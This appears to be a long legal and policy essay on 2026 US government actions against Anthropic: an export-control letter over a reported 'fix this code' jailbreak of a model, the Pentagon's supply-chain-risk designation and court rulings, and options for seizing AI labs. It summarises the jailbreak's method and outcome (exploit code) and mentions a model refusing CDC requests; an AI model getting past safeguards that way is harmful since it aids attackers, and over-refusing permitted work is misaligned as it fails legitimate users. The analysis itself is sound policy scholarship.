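David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, gave the government's side on Saturday. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

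Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, describes a much smaller problem. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government had given its evidence only verbally. Before the release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

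By June 30 Anthropic had studied the Amazon report more closely. The researchers had got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read the report. In Kahn (2026), *‘Fix this code’*, Moussouris calls the bypass easy but argues that Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighs the risk of attackers using it. Moussouris is an outside expert, though Anthropic supplied the report.

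Both sides agree that there was a bypass, that officials wanted the model withdrawn, and that Anthropic did not withdraw it until the order came. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how much officials explained. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, supports the company's position on the danger. Stopping Fable from writing exploit code protects hardly anyone if a small, older model can write the same code.

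The government's best reply is that the finding mattered more as a sign of wider weakness than for its contents. If one simple request could get past the safeguards, others might too, and nobody could have ruled that out on Friday afternoon. The safeguards restricted a model with abilities that the public could not get anywhere else.

Later evidence weakens this reply. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. The improved version added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On the public evidence, the order looks like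 a false alarm, though officials could not have been sure of that at the time.

### What the letter did in law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It normally controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once.

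Lutnick's letter was of this kind and required a license to send the models out of the country, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that the letter would stay in force until the bureau sent another changing or rescinding it.

The letter cited two legal provisions. One of them, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries will use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text of the regulation also says that officials will review license applications with a presumption of denial. Military intelligence agencies would want a model that is good at breaking into computers, but it is much harder to see how the regulation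 supports a ban on access by Canadian programmers and British safety testers. The government could argue that any foreign user might pass access on to an adversary, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly allows interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. But in FindLaw's copy of the statute, the power applies to technology identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter released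 by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process.

Both provisions depend on whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending a controlled blueprint to Brazil is an export. Showing it to a Brazilian engineer in Chicago is also an export under the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

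*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control.

| Supposed export | Who would need a license to receive it | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would not reach them |
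| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter names the models and no particular outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau had long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

The letter took the broadest view, and the main argument against it is the bureau's own record. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A person who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that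 the bureau did not already have it.

The government could answer that a model's replies can help a rival copy it. In a practice called distillation, the rival asks the model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a program, which means working backward from object code, the form a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote. Reverse engineering is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is good, although distillation may recover more of a model's value than reverse engineering recovers from an ordinary program.

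There is also a free-speech argument. The Berman Amendment, part of the main American sanctions law, stops the government from using that law to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify, but the export regulations lack this limit. However, § 4817 itself forbids the secretary to use that power over any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the section that contains the Berman Amendment.

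If Fable's answers are informational materials, one of the letter's two legal grounds does not cover them. This argument is plausible, because in 2020 federal judges blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of the Berman Amendment. But a court might treat working attack code differently from a video, and the government could still rely on § 744.22, the letter's other ground.

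No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because ground lost to competitors during a suspension could not be regained. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped its suit. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

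### Standard, evidence, notice, equal treatment and review

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, not to the power itself. On the night of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government had published no standard that Anthropic could have checked Fable against. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but no public document defined that level. There was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak either. Anthropic has since proposed scoring four things: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can find it. By Anthropic's description,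 Amazon's technique would score low on the first two and high on the last. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, since it designed the scale after the incident. Even so, a published scale would have let the two sides argue about the severity of the jailbreak and not just whether Anthropic was serious.

The evidence was no better documented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). The demand to take the models down came less than a day after Amazon's call. Government testers had already worked on Fable before its release, but they had very little time to examine the bypass.

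Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. A source on Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute ultimatum without details, while officials describe hours of talks beforehand. Either way it was less than a day, and Anthropic's customers got almost no warning. The government had much more notice of the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed officials about the planned launch several times and that they had not objected.

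The government's best answer is to the charge of unequal treatment. Anthropic's competitors received no such letter, even though their models could reproduce what Amazon had found. But officials said they were concerned about the abilities behind Fable's safeguards, and that no other model had reached that level. A bypass could unlock much more in a strong model than in a weak one. That would be a sound reason for singling out one company if somebody outside the administration could check the officials' claim.

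Suspicion of the government's motives was natural because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A different department issued the June order, so the ruling does not show that the order was also retaliation, but it makes the government's reasons harder to trust.

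Limited review was the order's weakest point. Kessler confirmed that it had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court (50 U.S.C. § 4821, GovInfo). A challenger can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that case is harder to win. Anthropic negotiated rather than apply for a license, which officials would have reviewed with a presumption of denial.

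### Speed, secrecy and the reversal

An export control specialist might find much of this unremarkable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish these letters, which often come before broader public rules. Secrecy can also be sensible when a letter concerns a security flaw, since explaining the flaw might teach people to exploit it.

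The chip letters, however, are much narrower. They require licenses for sales to particular customers who may be involved in weapons programs, so they hardly affect other buyers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, and in practice it took a product away from Americans too. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented. A procedure that is tolerable for delaying a shipment to one factory may be a bad way to decide what hundreds of millions of people can use. Secrecy also protected little, because Kahn's article about the "fix this code" technique appeared three days after the order.

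The order's speed is easier to defend. If the bypass had opened up everything Mythos could do, attackers could have collected working exploits while Fable stayed online, and nobody could have taken them back. In that case, it would have been reasonable to act first and hear objections afterward. But once the models were offline, there was no emergency, and the department had time to explain itself. On June 24, twelve days after the order, The Next Web noted that the government still had not publicly specified its concern.

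The quick reversal also counts in the government's favor. It suggests that officials were willing to change their minds and that a suspension order is easier to undo than most of the alternatives. But the letter set no date by which they had to reconsider. The reversal also left the government's legal theory untested, since Legion no longer had an order to challenge, and officials can use the same theory against another company.

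### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out anything like it. Executive Order 14409, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

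Section 3(c), the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and advance approval, only prevents officials from citing the framework as their authority for a licensing system. They can still use powers they get from other laws, which the order expressly preserves. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The June 12 letter relied on export law, so it did not violate the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified an obvious weakness in the voluntary framework: major developers might decline to take part. The threat of export controls largely fixes that. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose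 developers skip the voluntary route.

OpenAI was the first company to release a major model under these conditions. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had asked for the limit. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

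Such a process did follow, but the White House has kept the rules from the public. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to institutions such as Britain's, which need early access to models for their testing.

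Six companies signed a White House accord on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence chief seems an unlikely choice to make the system more open. Also in October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, again raised the threat of export controls.

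Like licensing, the arrangement may allow the government to stop a release. But it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies, such as published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal. People who opposed a licensing statute because it would burden developers may have ended up with something less predictable.

### Cooperation under threat

Legitimacy depends partly on whether this cooperation is really voluntary. Consent is one of Beetham's three tests of legitimacy, and an agreement that a company signs under obvious duress fails it.

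The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with federal testers in August 2024 look voluntary, since the government had not yet used export controls against a model. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 looks much less voluntary, because OpenAI accepted the limit two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products overnight. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI presented the limit as the best route to a wider release.

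It is harder to tell whether Anthropic made its own promises freely. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, dedicated staff, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered most of this anyway. But a company that has just got its newest models back cannot easily complain about the terms, even if it dislikes them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

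Cooperation under threat can still be voluntary. Restaurants keep their kitchens clean partly because an inspector can close them, and nobody thinks this makes food safety law illegitimate. But restaurants can read the rules, and courts have usually confirmed the inspector's power. AI developers face a threat that no court has tested, used to support a framework that only selected companies have seen. If the Commerce Department has no legal power over remote access, companies are making concessions to avoid an order that the government has no right to issue, which is close to duress. If it does have that power, the companies are more like the restaurants, except that most of the industry cannot read the rules.

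If a developer declined early government access, released its model and suffered no retaliation, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary. Kessler's answer to Congress suggested that a company that refused should expect export controls. The six companies that signed the September accord had reason to know this, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed with the accord, although some probably did.

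## Forcing a company to give access: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The companies that signed the September accord had also seen what happened when Anthropic refused a military demand. In February 2026, more than three months before the export-control letter, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude, and threatened to force it to comply if it refused. The Pentagon already used Claude and wanted to use it more freely, not to find out whether it was dangerous.

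### Inspecting a model and using it

Officials who have access to a model for inspection run it to learn whether it is dangerous, and they can stop once they have their answer. Those who have access to use it for work, such as translating intercepted messages or planning an attack, keep running it for as long as it is helpful.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is hard to separate from using those abilities, because both require a version without safeguards. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can write malware that shuts down a power station. With its safeguards on, the model refuses, so they ask for a version without them. If that version succeeds, the testers have learned that the model is dangerous, but they also have working malware. Somebody then has to decide whether to delete it or pass it to colleagues whose job is attacking foreign computers.

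Those colleagues may work for the same agency. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the voluntary framework covers, also spies on foreign computers. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. Anthropic had willingly offered Mythos to the government, so this was not an abuse of inspection. But an agency that tests models and also wants to use them has a reason to keep its access after the tests end.

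Officials who inspect models also learn which ones are worth demanding. Unless the law that grants them access limits how they may use it, they can use it for a new purpose without asking the company or a court again.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, the Korean War statute behind President Biden's reporting rule, lets the president both gather information from companies and direct what they do. Title VII lets the president demand reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property. Title I lets the president issue priority orders, which companies must fill before anyone else's, and require companies to accept contracts they are able to perform. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War.

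*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law's reach depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the paper includes several good arguments for the government's side.

| Demand | Power the government would use | Strength of its legal case |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and test results | Information-gathering | Fairly strong, though no court ruled on Biden's use of it |
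| The existing model, ahead of other customers | Priority orders | Strong, since agencies regularly buy software this way |
| The existing model without its usage limits | Priority orders or allocation | Disputed |
| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Compelled contracts | Weaker, and untested |

Government testing of a model probably falls between the first two demands. Officials could call the testing an inspection of the company's property, but no court has decided whether running a model counts as inspecting it.

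Lawyers disagree most about whether the government can demand the existing model without its usage limits, which is what the Pentagon wanted. The government can argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the weights do not change. Anthropic can argue that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The Act's regulations help Anthropic by letting a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". But the Commerce Department can override that exception, and the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thinks neither side's argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

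Retraining is harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily supply. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it did not. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

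The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to do so. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Pentagon would, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. But it would face a new free-speech argument, that forcing a developer to retrain a model compels the developer to express values it rejects.

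The threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, because defying an order under the Act is a crime and a company has to weigh that risk before any judge has ruled. But such a threat may reduce political support for the Act, which Congress has to renew periodically. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

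### From a contract term to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was permissive enough to allow offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But Anthropic had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

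In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". According to Lin's judgment, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

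Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how Hegseth could justify both threats, since they imply that Claude was both too risky for the military to buy and too important to do without.

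Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

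The Pentagon never invoked the Act. It came closest to forcing access when it told Anthropic to keep providing Claude during the phase-out, and Amodei had already offered to help with a transition.

On March 3 Hegseth signed a formal designation under two statutes. It relied on a four-page risk memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

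### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier that forbids a lawful use of Claude overrides decisions that belong to elected officials. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and military commanders answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. Every supplier could also forbid something different. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, put the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize officials and decline their business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

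There is also a practical argument about the safety of troops. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack may not have time to make that call. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but in combat, people could die before anyone fixed a similar refusal. The Pentagon also feared that a supplier with strong moral views might secretly build them into a future model.

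The war with Iran made these worries more pressing. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that humans were making the final decisions. If so, the military was fighting without the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic's policy ruled out.

Elected officials should decide how the military fights, as the democratic argument holds, but this does not mean a company must sell the military whatever it asks for. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) described Anthropic as the last of its peers not supplying the military's new internal network. An article in Lawfare argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon replied that ending its own contracts would not address Anthropic's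 role as a subcontractor to other suppliers. The concern is reasonable, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

The word "lawful" also limits surveillance less than it seems to, because executive branch lawyers often decide in secret what surveillance the law permits, and the third-party doctrine gives them wide discretion. A contract term is a poor substitute for a statute on AI surveillance, but Congress had not passed one. Rozenshtein sensibly concludes that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic.

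The argument about troops applies better to refusals trained into a model than to the limits in Anthropic's contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If an officer had crossed a contractual limit in an emergency, Claude would have kept running and the result would have been a legal dispute. A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use. The military can reduce the risk of a refusal in an emergency by testing models, and it does test each new Claude model before deploying it. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons could also protect troops, since an unreliable weapon may attack its own side.

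### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older statute, and Trump's and Hegseth's broader bans, before Lin in California.

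| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation and the broader bans | April 8: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on nearly every claim | September 25: the government wins, two votes to one |

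Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, which means the undisputed facts were enough to decide the case without a trial. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had said that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

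The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this because the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and nobody had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

Lin ruled that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. Notice might have changed the result, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that it could. Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting first, but found none here because the Pentagon itself decides when to deploy a new model. Nine days earlier,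 the D.C. Circuit had required similar notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company.

Lin also found that Hegseth had ignored the statute's safeguards. He had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he said only that none were available. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

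The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had already told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But before the March injunction, contractors had only Hegseth's public order to go by, and many began looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic.

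The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. Its April order, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September, the court upheld the designation under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On the retaliation claim, it found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

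The majority also read the statute broadly. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that manipulating a product requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

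Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a contract term that the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive. That is a serious problem because openly stating contract terms is very different from hiding malicious code in a product.

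Both courts could be right about their own statutes, since only the older statute requires an adversary. But they gave conflicting explanations of why the government acted. Lin's explanation rests on a government memo, which is strong evidence that Anthropic's public criticism mattered. Lin also inferred from a later government filing that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This inference is harder to believe, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that choice in his ultimatum. Anthropic's refusal and its criticism probably both contributed to the government's decision.

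On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain but does not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott.

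### A security power used for another purpose

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model and did not claim to be preventing a catastrophe. A government worried about catastrophic risk would usually want more limits. The dispute therefore provides no evidence about whether forced access would prevent disasters, and little about how judges would treat an official who had good evidence that one was coming. It is better evidence of how officials use broad security powers.

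According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older supply-chain statute in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on classified military networks. Fifteen years later, Hegseth used it against an American company that would not change a contract. Officials could similarly misuse a law that gave them access to dangerous models for testing, by using the models themselves or punishing their makers. One dispute under one administration cannot show how often this would happen. It may also be unrepresentative of how companies respond, because Anthropic fought in public and a company that quietly gave in would leave no court record.

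The government's argument about unpredictability could matter a great deal for laws on catastrophic risk. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that it might not work as the government wanted. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability were enough to trigger an emergency power, officials could use it against any frontier developer, including one they simply disliked. A law on catastrophic risk would therefore need to require evidence about the particular model.

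Judges would still have to decide how much to trust that evidence. Just Security argues that courts should defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but not to a security label that officials use to punish public advocacy. The distinction is good but may be hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Lin could identify the motive partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media. A more careful official would cite classified test results and not mention the company's opinions.

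Punishing a developer for its public statements could also make catastrophes harder to foresee. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin that the government's actions would chill debate among those who best understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". That was only a prediction, and Anthropic itself kept criticizing the government. But an injunction protected Anthropic, and other companies could not count on getting one.

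Even quick judicial review may be too slow to prevent the harm from forced access. Lin blocked the designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to reach its main ruling. An injunction could restore Anthropic's right to compete for contracts, but if officials had copied a model's weights during those 17 days, no judge could reliably undo the copying.

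## Seizure and state ownership of AI

Officials who copy a model's weights while a court is still hearing the case have in effect seized the model. A government that seizes a model openly must also decide whether to hold it for a week or permanently, whether to take the model alone or the whole company, and whether to lock the weights away or use them. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues, "nationalization" is a poor word for these options because the important questions are who holds a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use.

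### What the state would have to take

| Form | What the state must obtain for it to work | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary custody of a dangerous system | Every running copy, the credentials that control them, and engineers who can find them | One missed copy |
| Expropriation of weights | Every stored copy, and a way to keep the company from training a replacement | The company still has its chips, data and staff |
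| Expropriation of chips | The data centers, or the ability to switch them off | Data centers abroad |
| Full nationalization | Weights, chips, training data and most of the staff | Resignations |
| Soft nationalization | Something the company needs, such as contracts, chips or electricity | A company that can do without it |

Custody is useless against a runaway system unless it is complete. Since even OpenAI missed a checkpoint on its own servers, officials would need the company's engineers to work for them, at least for a few days. President Truman had a similar problem when he seized most of the American steel industry in 1952. His commerce secretary told the presidents of the seized companies to keep running the mills for the United States, and they obeyed under protest.

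Seizing only a model's weights would achieve little if the company could train the model again. Seizing the company's chips would stop it, but only where American officials can reach them. A court could order an American company to switch off its servers in Abu Dhabi, and staff in California could probably do it remotely. If the staff refused, or if the host government wanted the chips to keep running, the US government would have to negotiate.

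Full nationalization depends even more on the staff. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the government could buy out the shareholders but could not make the engineers stay. Much of the engineers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, a problem jhallard discusses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Even China, which has far more leverage over its companies, has this difficulty. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to steer its AI companies instead of seizing them, because a state laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

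The Cairo Review describes soft nationalization as the most likely path in the United States, and one that has already begun. In its account, the government starts with reports and tests, then sets conditions on training and release, and finally draws companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure is an option for a crisis. Events that could make seizure more likely include a model crossing a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. The last two would be reasons to take a model to use it, not to stop it.

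### A president who seizes an AI company

The main American precedent on seizure is the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman seized the nation's steel mills on April 8, a few hours before a nationwide strike, because he believed a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea. He reported to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. On June 2 the Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, that neither authorized the seizure, and that taking private property to keep labor disputes from halting production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers."

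Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which measures a president's power by what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power, according to Jackson | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | At its greatest: the president's own powers plus all that Congress can delegate | A statute lets the president take custody of a model that has escaped its developer |
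| Neither granted nor denied authority | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | AI agents are spreading and no statute covers the situation |
| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its lowest | A statute requires a court order first, and the president does not wait for one |

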